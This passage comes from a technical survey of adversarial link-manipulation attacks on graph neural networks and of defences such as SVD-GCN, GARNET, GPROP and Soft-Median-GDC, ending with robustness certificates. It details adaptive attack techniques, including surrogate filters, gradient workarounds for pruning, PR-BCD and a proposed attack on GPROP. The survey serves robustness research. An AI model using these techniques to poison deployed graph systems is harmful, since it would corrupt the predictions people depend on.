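Suppose the MLP reaches 60% accuracy. One model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 60% at a budget of 10%, and another's falls in a straight line from 70% to 60% at a budget of 20%. Their RAUCs are equal because the second model's slower decline offsets its lower clean accuracy. For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues used the ordinary area under the curve, since the attacks had succeeded on nearly every target by the maximum budget.

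On average, the adaptive attacks lowered the area by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a plain GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, though less than their inventors reported.

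The 40% is a relative fall in the area, not a loss of 40 points of accuracy. It comes from two small citation graphs, and results differed between them. GRAND, for example, held up better on Citeseer than on Cora ML. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack may exist. Researchers have worked on attacks against GCNs for much longer than on attacks against these defences, so the comparison with the GCN probably favours the defences.

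Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks matter in practice because real attackers seldom know the model, its settings and the data in full. But they needed only about half an hour to build a working first version of their attack on Jaccard-GCN, and three days for SVD-GCN. Much of the protection would therefore have to come from keeping the filter secret.

### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

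When attacking SVD-GCN, Nettack wasted its budget on links that the filter then erased. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD were unreliable because the eigenvectors and the gradients computed through them change erratically when the matrix changes slightly. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the filter with a simpler approximation while searching for harmful links.

Their idea is to treat each row of the adjacency matrix as a point in space. Adding a link between i and j moves the point for i one unit along coordinate j. The filter projects the points onto the subspace spanned by the r leading eigenvectors, so only part of that movement survives. The projection matrix P has the diagonal entries

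P(j, j) = Σ vₖ(j)²,

summed over the r eigenvectors, and P(j, j) is the part of a movement along coordinate j that remains on that coordinate. Since a link changes the rows of both its ends, they averaged the two values:

W(i, j) = (P(i, i) + P(j, j)) / 2.

A link with W near 1 should pass through almost intact, and one with W near 0 should vanish. If δA is the matrix of changes, the attack approximates the filter's output as

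filter(A + δA) ≈ filter(A) + W ∘ δA,

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The filtered clean graph needs computing only once. The second term is easy to differentiate, so PGD can search for links that are both harmful to the GCN and likely to survive. Nettack can use the same information by adding log W to its score for each candidate. After the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the chosen links against the real SVD-GCN with its filter in place.

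Only links involving a small set of nodes can have high values of W. The diagonal entries of P add up to r, so with r = 50 and Cora ML's 2,485 nodes they average only 0.02. In one version of the attack, Mujkanovic and colleagues ignored links with W below 0.2. A link can reach 0.2 only if at least one of its nodes has a diagonal entry of 0.2 or more, and at most 250 nodes can. The attacks on SVD-GCN did connect nodes with very high degree and high closeness centrality, which means a short average distance to the rest of the graph.

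In the small example with the hub and the separate pair, P is 1 for the hub, 1/9 for each of its neighbours and 0 for the pair. A false link to one of the pair has W = 0.5 if it comes from the hub and W = 0.06 if it comes from one of the hub's neighbours. Running the real filter on the altered graphs gives these links weights of about 1.10 and 0.16. The approximation is too low in both cases because it leaves out how the new link changes the eigenvectors, but it still gives the more effective link the higher value.

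Before filtering, both links had a weight of 1. The filter strengthens the false link to the hub and reduces the weight of the genuine link between the pair to 0.12, so the node with both links receives about nine times as much from its false neighbour as from its real one. A filter that favours central nodes can therefore make a model more vulnerable than it would be without a filter.

On Cora ML, accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the links (about 100). Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. Under global attack, SVD-GCN's RAUC was below 0.02 out of a possible 1.

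The original argument for the filter was that attacks mostly affect the smaller singular values. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large ones more and the small ones less. Some effective attacks on the plain GCN also changed the large singular values. SVD-GCN therefore relies on a pattern that particular attacks produce but that an attacker can avoid.

Entezari and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack themselves. They replaced the leading part of Nettack's change matrix with that of the clean adjacency matrix and added the result to the graph. This attack harmed SVD-GCN much less than the later one did, even though it gave many node pairs fractional links, which the usual rules forbid.

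Pro-GNN was harder to attack because its graph changes during training. Links that worked against one training run often failed when the random starting values changed. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by computing the attack against several separately trained models, switching between them at random. They also left out the low-rank part of Pro-GNN's training when it hindered the search, and started the search from links that worked against a GCN. The graphs they produced for Pro-GNN also harmed many other defences.

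### GARNET's rebuilt graph

GARNET, by Deng and colleagues, also uses the leading eigenvectors. It uses them to give each node a position, then builds a new graph by linking nodes that lie close together, instead of training a model on the low-rank matrix.

GARNET starts with a normalised adjacency matrix, in which each link's entry is 1 divided by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees. It then computes the leading eigenvectors, typically about 50, and uses them to give each node a set of coordinates. For an eigenvector vₖ with eigenvalue μₖ, node i has the coordinate √|μₖ| · vₖ(i). GARNET then links every node to its nearest neighbours, also around 50, which gives far more links than Cora originally had.

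GARNET then prunes this dense graph. For each link, it divides the spectral distance between the two linked nodes in the new graph by their squared distance in the original coordinates. The spectral distance is large when few good routes in the new graph join the two nodes. GARNET keeps the links with a high ratio and deletes the rest. It therefore prefers links that join nearby nodes and that other links cannot easily replace. Pruning added about two points of accuracy on top of the gain from the new graph.

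On Cora, GARNET raised a GCN's accuracy under Metattack from 56.28% to 73.89%, but lowered accuracy on the clean graph by 1.7 points. It also worked on graphs without homophily, where SVD-GCN and GNNGuard did worse than an undefended model. On ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, an attack that changed 50% of the links reduced a GCN's accuracy from 70.74% to 39.12%. With GARNET, accuracy fell from 69.91% to 60.88%. The filter ran on a graph of 2.4 million products in about four hours, including training.

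GARNET depends on the attack leaving the leading eigenvectors almost unchanged, the assumption that failed for SVD-GCN. Deng and colleagues tested this assumption with LowBlow, an attack by Entezari and colleagues designed to alter the leading layers. They combined each filter with GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Accuracy on Cora with 20% of links changed (%) | Metattack | LowBlow |
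|---|---|---|
| Undefended GPRGNN | 74.27 | 74.77 |
| Low-rank filter | 78.50 | 26.03 |
| Pro-GNN | 76.29 | 69.88 |
| GARNET | 81.34 | 77.71 |

The low-rank filter collapsed, much as it did for Mujkanovic and colleagues, but GARNET still beat the undefended model by almost three points. Deng and colleagues attribute GARNET's lead to the large number of neighbours in the rebuilt graph. Small shifts in position change the exact order of a node's neighbours, but most of the nearest 50 stay the same.

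This is useful evidence, but LowBlow was a weak test of GARNET because it targets low-rank filters in general and does not account for GARNET's nearest-neighbour step or pruning. Even so, GARNET's lead over the undefended model shrank from seven points to three. Deng and colleagues did not compute an attack directly against GARNET because choosing nearest neighbours is not differentiable, but the attack on SVD-GCN got around a similar problem with an approximation. An attacker with a single target could also avoid gradients by trying each possible link change and running the whole defence each time.

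### Filters since 2025

Newer methods try to replace the fixed rules with better ones. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) compares the input graph with a nearest-neighbour graph, much as GARNET does, and removes the links that appear least stable. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) scores links by their influence on a measure of the graph's complexity and removes the highest-scoring ones. It relies on evidence that attacks tend to add high-scoring links. That evidence may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who would look for harmful links with low scores.

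Fan and colleagues object to the preset cut-offs in SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN. Nobody knows how many links an attacker has added, so a fixed cut-off may remove too few or too many. Their method, TopFeaRe, models an attack as a disturbance to a dynamic system and looks for a stable state that accounts for both links and features. They report that it defends against four common attacks better than earlier methods do.

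Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, train a separate model, GPR-GAE, to repair the graph. It describes each node with several filters based on generalised PageRank. Each filter learns its own weights for neighbours at different distances, and a negative weight can suppress a neighbourhood. The model learns to restore a clean graph from randomly altered copies. It then repairs an attacked graph through a series of small corrections instead of deleting links all at once.

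Lee and Park prove that these corrections settle on a stable graph if the purifier shrinks differences between nearby graphs. On a new graph, how close the result is to the clean version depends on how well the training generalizes. The method also needs a clean graph to learn from. Lee and Park restrict it to evasion attacks, so it doesn't address the poisoning that the other filters were designed for.

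### Adding attributes to personalised PageRank

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribute-Augmented PPR Meets Self-Loops* that earlier defences misjudged neighbours because they relied too heavily on either links or node attributes. Their method, GPROP, computes a personalised PageRank from both, uses it to weight the links and prunes the weakest. It can be added to different kinds of GNN.

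One way to build such a score is to make the random walk more likely to move to neighbours with similar features. Suppose a target has three genuine neighbours with similarity 0.5 and one false neighbour with similarity 0.1. An ordinary walk moves from the target to the false neighbour with probability 1/4. If the probabilities are proportional to similarity, this falls to 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. Later steps still raise the scores of neighbours that share other neighbours with the target, as in ordinary personalised PageRank.

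GPROP's other component adjusts the self-loop, which is the weight on a node's own features when they are averaged with its neighbours' features. If a node has value +1, one genuine neighbour with +1 and one false neighbour with −1, the average with equal weights is 0.33. Doubling the node's own weight raises it to 0.50. GPROP sets the self-loop weight according to the node's degree, so that unreliable neighbours have less influence.

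Wang and colleagues report that GPROP consistently outperformed existing methods on several benchmark datasets. Their abstract doesn't give a formula for the score or the self-loop, name the datasets or attacks, mention adaptive attacks, or report accuracy on clean or attacked graphs. It therefore isn't enough to judge how large the gain is, how much accuracy GPROP loses on a clean graph, or whether the gain would hold against an attacker who knows the filter.

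### What an adaptive test of GPROP should try

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that successful attacks on GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, so the false links kept a high weight. In the walker example, a false neighbour with similarity 0.5 would again receive 1/4 of the first steps, and the attribute part of the score would not reveal the false link.

Such neighbours may not be hard to find. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN only had to link papers that shared at least one word, and they linked papers of different classes as often as attacks on an undefended GCN did. GNNGuard was stricter and forced the attacker to use more links within the same class. But Cora ML has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, and an attacker with a 2% budget needs only 101 of them. Even if a filter rejected 99% of all pairs, the attacker would still have about 31,000 to choose from. Only an experiment can show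 whether enough of these would do serious harm.

Results were no more reassuring on a larger graph, ogbn-arxiv, where Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a version of Jaccard-GCN that used cosine similarity. In a single run, it offered some protection against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one.

The link-based part of GPROP might still catch a false neighbour that has similar features but few other connections to the target. An adaptive attack should therefore favour candidates that already share neighbours with the target. It could also link the false neighbour to one of the target's genuine neighbours, which would give the walker another route. This second link uses more of the attack budget, so the test would show how much more budget an attacker needs to get past GPROP.

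Deleting links deserves as much attention as adding them, because deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard and a deleted citation removes both a genuine neighbour and the routes through it. Adding or deleting a link also changes the degree on which GPROP's self-loop depends. The attack should account for this change, because it could strengthen or weaken the target's reliance on its own features.

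Personalised PageRank should not prevent a gradient-based attack, because it is a weighted sum of walks of different lengths and an attacker can differentiate through the first several steps. Pruning is harder to attack this way, because a link below the cut-off has no effect and so no gradient. Against GNNGuard, Mujkanovic and colleagues changed the calculation so that gradients still reached the links the filter had removed. A test of GPROP could do the same while searching for an attack, then measure accuracy with the full filter restored.

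A much easier first check would be to run GPROP on the altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues released from their attacks as a basic test for new defences. If GPROP lost its advantage on any of them, that would show it isn't robust in the worst case. Passing would show much less, because SVD-GCN would partly pass the same test if the collection left out the graphs made specifically to defeat it.

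## Spreading information by personalised PageRank and taking a robust average

Soft-Median-GDC was one of the two defences that kept some advantage in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. It uses personalised PageRank to give each node a longer list of neighbours, then combines the neighbours' vectors with something closer to a median than a mean. The method doesn't depend on removing false links.

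### A longer list of neighbours

The PageRank part is graph diffusion convolution (GDC). Klicpera, Weißenberger and Günnemann (2019) proposed it in *Diffusion Improves Graph Learning* to improve accuracy on ordinary graphs, not to stop attackers. They argued that links in real graphs are often noisy or depend on an arbitrary threshold, so a model shouldn't rely only on direct neighbours.

GDC starts from a matrix T of step probabilities, where T(v, u) is the chance that a walker at u moves to v. It adds up walks of every length j:

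S = Σ α(1 − α)^j · T^j.

Column s of S then holds the personalised PageRank scores PPR(s, v). Almost every pair of nodes gets a score above zero, so GDC keeps only the k largest scores in each column, or those above a cut-off. It rescales the remaining scores and uses them as link weights. Any ordinary GNN can then run on the new graph.

Klicpera and colleagues compare this to a filter that smooths noise out of an image. Before the cut, the sum leaves the eigenvectors of T unchanged and turns each eigenvalue λ into α/(1 − (1 − α)λ). With α = 0.15, an eigenvalue of 1 stays at 1, while 0.5 falls to 0.26. GDC therefore favours the leading eigenvectors, as SVD-GCN does, but weakens the others gradually instead of deleting them. It also assumes homophily, since a wider average only helps if nearby nodes mostly share a class.

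How much GDC dilutes a false link depends on what else the false neighbour is linked to. Suppose a target s has three genuine neighbours, all linked to one another, and an attacker links s to a node f that has no other links. In one GCN layer, f gets 27% of the weight in s's average, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. With personalised PageRank and α = 0.15, f gets only 8%, because a random walk that reaches f must either stop there or return directly to s.

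The result is different if f belongs to a tight group of four nodes of its own. The GCN layer then gives f 19% of the weight. PageRank gives f only 11%, but it gives the rest of f's group another 16%, so the false side has 27% in total. If all four of those nodes belong to the wrong class, a layer of GDC makes this attack stronger than a layer of GCN does. (Two GCN layers without the σ step would give the false side 20%.)

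### When the cut cannot remove a false link

Keeping only the k largest scores can't be relied on to remove an attacker's link for most targets in a citation graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a version with α = 0.15 and k = 64.

Consider a plain random walk without self-loops, and an attacker who links a node v to a target s that had d links. The target now has d + 1 links, and walks that halt at v after one step already give v a score of α(1 − α)/(d + 1). Longer walks can only add to this, so

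PPR(s, v) ≥ α(1 − α)/(d + 1) = 0.1275/(d + 1).

The cut can remove v only if 64 other nodes score at least as much. Since all the scores add up to 1, v's score would then have to be at most 1/65, or about 0.0154. With d = 7 the lower bound is 0.0159, so the false neighbour is always kept if the target had seven links or fewer. The target's own score is at least 0.15, which leaves at most 0.85 for the other nodes and extends the result to eight links. Papers in Cora ML have four links on average.

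The same reasoning applies when an attacker adds several links, as long as the target ends up with no more than nine. A lower α weakens the result because the walker is less likely to stop so close to its starting node. With α = 0.1, the limit falls from eight original links to five. For a hub with 100 links, the cut may well remove the false neighbour, but if it does, it must also remove at least 36 genuine ones.

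Unlike the plain walk, Soft-Median-GDC adds a self-loop to every node, so the walker sometimes stays put. This lowers the chance of moving to v at any one step but gives the walker more attempts to move there. With these attempts included, the bound becomes α(1 − α)/(d + 1 + α), but the limits of seven and eight links stay the same.

The other change matters more. Soft-Median-GDC uses the GCN's symmetric normalisation, which multiplies v's score by

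√((d(s) + 1)/(d(v) + 1)),

with both degrees counted after the attack. For a target with eight links, this raises the score of a neighbour with two links by a factor of 1.7 and cuts the score of a neighbour with 80 links to a third. The GCN's preference for poorly connected neighbours is back, and an attacker can use it to get past the cut.

The scores no longer add up to 1 either, but their sum is at most √((d(s) + 1)/2) because every node the walker can reach has at least one link. Repeating the argument with this limit shows that a false neighbour with one link before the attack always survives if the target had five or fewer links. Hubs are no longer guaranteed to survive, but many still will, because real scores are rarely spread evenly over 65 nodes.

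### Averages that resist outliers

The false neighbour usually stays on the list, so much depends on how the model combines the vectors. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) treats this as a problem in robust statistics. An attacker who adds a link adds a data point to an average. One extreme point can move a mean any distance, but an attacker must control half the points to do the same to a median. Statisticians call this share the breakdown point, and 0.5 is the best possible value for estimators of this kind. In one neighbourhood that Nettack had altered, outliers made up about a quarter of the points and pushed the GCN's average outside the region enclosed by the clean points.

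One generalisation of the median to vectors is the medoid, the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Choosing a single point wastes the rest and gives no smooth gradient for training. The Soft Medoid instead gives every point a weight that falls as its total distance to the others rises:

s(i) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ a(j) · ‖x(j) − x(i)‖) / Z.

Here x(i) is neighbour i's vector, a(j) is the weight of link j in the graph, the sum runs over all j, and Z makes the values s(i) add up to 1. T is now a temperature, unrelated to the matrix above. The layer's output is

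c · Σ s(i) · a(i) · x(i),

where c restores the original total weight. As T approaches zero the Soft Medoid becomes the medoid, and as T grows it becomes the GCN's usual weighted average.

A simple case shows why the breakdown point is high. Suppose all n clean points are at zero, all m false ones are together at distance p, and every link weight is 1. The total distance to the other points is m·p for a clean point and n·p for a false one, so each false point's weight is exp(−(n − m)p/T) times that of a clean one. If clean points are in the majority, this ratio shrinks much faster than p grows, so very distant false points have almost no effect. Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is 0.5 at any finite temperature.

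This guarantee only ensures that the error stays finite, and a finite error can still change a prediction. It also concerns points that move infinitely far away, which real nodes can't do. Geisler and colleagues didn't work out how large the error could get. They reported that the Soft Medoid made models three times as robust on Cora ML, 5.5 times as robust on Citeseer and eight times as robust for nodes with few links.

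A drawback of the Soft Medoid is that it compares every pair of neighbours. A list of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and the model has to repeat the work for each node in each layer. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced it with the Soft Median, which needs only 64 distances. It takes the weighted median of each coordinate separately, which gives a central point x̄, and then weights each neighbour by its distance from that point:

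s(i) = exp(−‖x̄ − x(i)‖ / (T√m)) / Z,

where m is now the number of coordinates. The output has the same form as before, and the breakdown point is again 0.5.

Suppose a node and its three genuine neighbours have the value +1, a false neighbour has −1, and all five values have equal weight. The ordinary mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. With T = 0.5, the Soft Median gives the false neighbour about 2% of the weight of a genuine one, so the result is 0.99. But if the attacker adds enough false neighbours to form a majority, the robust averages are worse than the mean. With five false neighbours instead of one, the median is −1 and the Soft Median is −0.97, while the mean is −0.11.

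With GDC, the result depends on which side holds a majority of the PageRank weight. In the earlier example with two tight groups, one false link gave the false side 27% of the weight. Three such links, each to a separate group, would give it 48%, and four would give it 53%.

Geisler and colleagues note that the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without GDC. This is probably because a typical node in a citation graph has only a handful of neighbours, and the middle of so small a group is hard to locate. Lowering the Soft Median's temperature from a high value made their models more robust and slightly less accurate on clean graphs, but lowering it past a certain point reduced both robustness and accuracy. On the small graphs, they usually chose a temperature of 0.2 or 0.5.

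### What PageRank and the median each contributed

To test the Soft Median on larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues needed an attack that would fit in memory. PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes, and ogbn-arxiv has more than 14 billion pairs. Their attack, projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time. It updates the block as PGD would, keeps the pairs that look promising, and replaces the others with a fresh random sample. After several hundred rounds, it stops resampling and refines the remaining pairs. A full PGD attack on ogbn-arxiv would have needed about 1 TB of memory, while PR-BCD needed about 4 GB.

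They also replaced cross-entropy, the usual objective for the attack to maximise, with the tanh margin. Cross-entropy keeps rising as wrong predictions become more wrong, so the attack wastes link changes on nodes that are already misclassified. The tanh margin concentrates the attack on nodes close to the boundary between two classes. With 10% of the links changed on Cora ML, PGD left a GCN with 72.0% accuracy using cross-entropy and 66.2% using the tanh margin.

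The main results partly separate the effect of PageRank from that of the median. All the models were trained on the clean graph, a version of Cora ML with 2,810 papers, and the attacker then changed 10% of the links. The comparison includes PR-BCD and a greedy version of it, which flips the links with the largest gradients in each round and rarely undoes a choice.

| Accuracy on Cora ML (%) | Clean | PR-BCD, transferred from a GCN | Greedy, adaptive | PR-BCD, adaptive |
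|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 64.5 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| GCN with GDC | 84.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 64.5 |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.0 |

Against the transferred attack, GDC added about three points and the Soft Median another eight. Against the adaptive PR-BCD attack, GDC added one point and the Soft Median 4.5, so the total gain was about half as large. Against the greedy attack, PageRank alone seemed to add more than eight points, but a stronger search removed nearly all of that gain.

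These figures show that replacing the neighbour list with PageRank scores is a poor defence by itself. On Citeseer it didn't help against the transferred PR-BCD attack. Accuracy was 56.2% with GDC and 56.8% without, compared with 66.7% for the Soft Median with GDC. The improvement can't all be credited to the median, because the two seem to need each other and the comparison doesn't include a median without PageRank.

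The combined defence was most useful at medium attack budgets. When the adaptive attacker could change only 1% of the links on Cora ML, Soft Median GDC reached 79.6% accuracy and the plain GCN 79.2%. At 25%, the accuracies were 61.5% and 47.8%. At 50%, the defended model fell to 56.4%, below the roughly 60% that a neural network that ignores the links achieves on this dataset.

The Soft Medoid did about as well as the Soft Median, with 76.1% against the transferred attack and 81.9% on the clean graph. Geisler and colleagues also tested how many link changes a model's predictions provably withstand when it uses either one. On Cora ML the Soft Medoid scored 5.5 and the GCN 1.84, which agrees with the threefold gain in the 2020 paper. On Citeseer the scores were 3.64 and 1.24, again a factor of about three.

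When the PGD attack changed a quarter of the links, it shifted the Soft Median's output vectors 20% less than those of the ordinary weighted sum.

On larger graphs, Geisler and colleagues could test Soft Median GDC only against transferred global attacks. An adaptive global attack has to differentiate through the PageRank scores of all nodes at once, which they could do only by inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every node. On ogbn-arxiv, a transferred attack on 10% of the links reduced accuracy to 23.5% for the GCN, 29.7% for the GCN with GDC and 42.0% for Soft Median GDC. The defence also lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 70.6% to 66.6%. Given how much the gain on Cora ML shrank under an adaptive attack, the advantage on ogbn-arxiv is probably overstated.

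### PPRGo and an attack on its PageRank scores

To classify a node, a two-layer GNN must collect the neighbours of its neighbours, and in a large graph there can be millions of these. PPRGo, a model from 2020, avoids this by using PageRank instead of layers. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a vector without using any links. PPRGo then takes a single average of the vectors of the k nodes with the highest personalised PageRank scores for the target, weighted by those scores. The computation needed for one prediction therefore doesn't depend on the size of the graph. Replacing the average with a Soft Median gives a version of PPRGo defended against structural attacks.

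The same design makes an adaptive attack on one target cheap. Geisler and colleagues let the attacker change the links that lead from the target to the nodes it draws on, which alters a single row of the table of step probabilities. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result about how an inverse matrix responds to such a change, then gives the new scores without solving the whole PageRank equation again. For a plain random walk and a target s it works out to

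PPR′(s, v) = PPR(s, v) + PPR(s, s) · (1 − α) · Δ(v) / (α − (1 − α) · Δ(s)).

Here Δ(v) is the average score that v gets from the target's new neighbours, minus the average it got from the old ones. A node's score rises if the new neighbours are closer to it than the old ones were. On the path a–b–c with α = 0.15, adding a one-way link from a to c raises c's score, as computed from a, from 0.195 to 0.298.

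Every term in the formula changes smoothly with the link weights, so PR-BCD can compute gradients directly through the PageRank scores without a surrogate model. Keeping only the k largest scores for each node makes the calculation approximate, but when Geisler and colleagues recomputed the scores after the attack, the difference was usually negligible.

This allowed attacks on single nodes in graphs far larger than those used in earlier studies. Products is a graph of 2.4 million items sold on Amazon, and Papers100M is a citation graph with 111 million nodes. The table shows how often PR-BCD changed a prediction when its budget equalled the target's number of links.

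| Successful attacks on single nodes (%) | Cora ML | Citeseer | Products | Papers100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.8 | 85.0 | 99.2 | – |
| PPRGo | 58.3 | 60.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| PPRGo with Soft Median | 41.7 | 51.7 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

On Cora ML, PPRGo without the median already gave most of the improvement over the GCN, although it differs from a GCN in more than its use of PageRank. On Products, PPRGo alone was nearly as vulnerable as the GCN, and almost all of the protection came from the median. Geisler and colleagues noticed that undefended models were generally more fragile on their larger graphs, but did not establish why.

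The defence's results on the two large graphs are impressive, but the paper's conclusion overstates them. The conclusion gives a fall in the attack's success rate from around 90% to 1%. In the detailed figures for Products, with a budget of half the target's links, the rate falls from 92.5% to 14.2%. The only rate near 1% at that budget is for a much weaker attack that picks links at random.

PR-BCD may also have missed more damaging links. On Papers100M it ran for 30 rounds with blocks of 2,500 candidates, so it examined at most 75,000 of the 111 million nodes that a target could be linked to. That was enough against the undefended PPRGo, where a link to almost any node of another class may work. An attack on a median needs neighbours that are both harmful and inconspicuous, which are presumably rarer. The Papers100M figures also come from a single run on about 40 targets.

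### Soft-Median-GDC under the attacks of 2022

Geisler and colleagues attacked their own defence directly, going further than almost anyone else in the field. Mujkanovic and colleagues still lowered its measured robustness. To do so, they had to solve two problems with gradients, which both arise because the defence ignores nodes that are not yet neighbours.

The cut to 64 neighbours leaves candidate links outside the list without a gradient, so Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out while searching for attacks. The Soft Median measures distances from the central point only for current neighbours, so they extended the calculation to every node in the graph, giving each possible neighbour a distance and a usable gradient. As with SVD-GCN, they measured the final accuracy with the complete defence restored.

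The attack's starting point also mattered. For attacks after training, PGD worked better when it started from links that already harmed a GCN. For poisoning, that start was not good enough, and the attack had to begin from a graph made to defeat Pro-GNN. Someone who ran a standard attack on Soft-Median-GDC from an empty start could easily have overestimated its robustness.

Successful attacks linked nodes of the same class more often than attacks on a GCN did, which suggests that the defence did suppress some links between classes. When the target was a single node, they also added false neighbours with features fairly similar to the target's, presumably to stay close to the median. Attacks on the whole graph worked without this similarity. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that when an attacker changes many links at once, the centre of each group moves and the false neighbours are no longer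 outliers.

Additions still outnumbered deletions, but deletions mattered more than they did against most other defences, as with GNNGuard. A robust average can play down a false neighbour, but it can't bring back a genuine one that has gone. Suppose a target has d genuine links, and an attacker with a budget of B adds a false links and deletes B − a genuine ones. The false share of the target's links is then

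a / (d − B + 2a).

If a target has four genuine links and the attacker has a budget of two, adding two false links makes 33% of the target's links false, while adding one and deleting one genuine link makes only 25% false. With a budget of six, adding six false links gives 60%, but deleting all four genuine links and adding two false ones gives 100%. Deleting links becomes the better strategy once the budget exceeds the target's degree, as it could in these tests. The same arithmetic applies to a GCN, but an attacker on a GCN can also gain by choosing false neighbours with extreme vectors, which a median largely prevents.

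The modest advantage that Soft-Median-GDC kept didn't depend on special tuning: on Cora ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues could hardly improve on the original settings.

Some of Soft-Median-GDC's advantage under attacks on single nodes may reflect a weaker test. The most effective of these attacks was usually a greedy brute-force search, which tries every possible link change around the target and runs the full model each time. Mujkanovic and colleagues skipped it for Soft-Median-GDC because recomputing personalised PageRank for every candidate change would have taken too much computation. A closed-form update like the one used against PPRGo might make the search feasible on a graph the size of Cora ML.

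## Proving predictions safe when they depend on PageRank

Testing a defence against attacks can reveal failures but can't prove that it works. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann found a way to compute certificates for models that average class scores using personalised PageRank. For these models, a defender can calculate the worst attack on a node instead of searching for it.

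### Classifying first and averaging afterwards

PPNP, the model introduced in *Predict then Propagate* (2018), runs a neural network on each node's features to give the node one score per class before using any links, as PPRGo does. It then averages these scores over the whole graph, weighted by personalised PageRank, while PPRGo averages over only the k nodes with the highest personalised PageRank.

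Exact PageRank weights are expensive to compute, so a faster version, APPNP, approximates them by repeating a simple step. *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising* (2020) gives it as

Z ← (1 − α) · Â · Z + α · H,

where H is the table of scores from the neural network, Â is the normalised adjacency matrix, and Z starts out equal to H. Each repetition carries the scores one link further and mixes some of the original scores back in.

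Label propagation, an older method, has the same form but no neural network. Each node with a known label starts with a score of 1 for its class and 0 for every other class, while unlabelled nodes start with all zeros. After the PageRank averaging, each node gets the class with the highest score.

Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced the symmetric normalisation that PPNP takes from the GCN with that of a plain random walk, so the weights in their version are true PageRank scores. They report that it predicts about as well as the original.

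### The worst-case margin

Suppose the model assigns target t to one class, and the defender wants to know whether an attacker could make a rival class win. Let g(v) be node v's score for the predicted class minus its score for the rival, both from the neural network alone. The target's margin is

m(t) = Σ PPR(t, v) · g(v),

with the sum over all nodes v. The prediction stands as long as the margin is positive for every rival class. Link changes alter the PageRank weights but leave g alone, because the network never looks at links. The worst-case margin is therefore

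m*(t) = min Σ PPR′(t, v) · g(v),

where the minimum runs over every graph the attacker could produce and PPR′ is the score on that graph. If m*(t) is positive for every rival, the prediction is safe. The general stability bound on PageRank was useless when the attacker could rewire the target itself, but this calculation can still give a guarantee because it takes the actual class scores into account.

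Suppose a target t links to two papers, a and b. The attacker may delete the link to b, add a link to a third paper f, or do both. The method treats links as one-way, so assume that a, b and f each link only to t and that the attacker can't change those links. Let g be 1 for t, 1 for a, 2 for b and −4 for f.

A walk from t alternates between t and its neighbours. t has 1/(2 − α) of the PageRank, which is 54% when α = 0.15, and its neighbours share the other 46% equally.

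| Attacker's choice | Average g of the target's neighbours | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Delete the link to b | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add a link to f | −0.33 | 0.39 |
| Both | −1.50 | −0.15 |

If the attacker can make only one change, the worst margin is 0.39, so the prediction is safe. With two changes, the worst margin becomes negative and the model predicts the rival class.

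### Finding the worst graph without trying them all

Here the defender only has to check four graphs, but 100 changeable links would give 2^100. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this search by treating the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices that affect both the next state and the reward. The states are the nodes, and at each node the attacker chooses which outgoing links the walker can follow. The attacker receives a reward of −g(v) each time the walker visits v.

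Let V(v) be the expected total of g that a walker collects from v until its next jump. It satisfies

V(v) = g(v) + (1 − α) · (average of V over the nodes v links to),

and the target's margin is α · V(t). The attacker wants V to be as low as possible.

Suppose the attacker may change at most b(v) of the links leaving each node v, with no limit on the total. Choices at one node then don't restrict choices at any other. The worst graph can be found with policy iteration, which repeats three steps:

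1. Solve the equations for V on the current graph.
2. At each node, compare every changeable link with the current average of V over the node's neighbours. Adding a link to a node below the average helps the attacker, and so does deleting a link to a node above it. The gain is the distance from the average.
3. Starting from the original graph, make the b(v) changes with the largest positive gains at each node. Stop if these are the same changes as in the previous round.

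In the example, V on the original graph is 7.97 for a, 8.97 for b and 2.97 for f, and the average over the target's neighbours is 8.47. Adding f gains 5.5 and deleting b gains 0.5, so an attacker allowed two changes makes both. On the new graph, these gains are 2.5 and 3.5. The attacker would choose the same two changes again, so the procedure stops.

Picking the largest gains works even though each change also alters the number of neighbours. If a node's current average is A, the change in the average is the sum of V(j) − A over all neighbours j in the new set, divided by their number. Step 3 makes that sum as low as the limit allows. Keeping the current neighbours gives a sum of zero, so the lowest sum is never positive. If it is negative, the average falls, and if it is zero, no permitted choice can lower the average.

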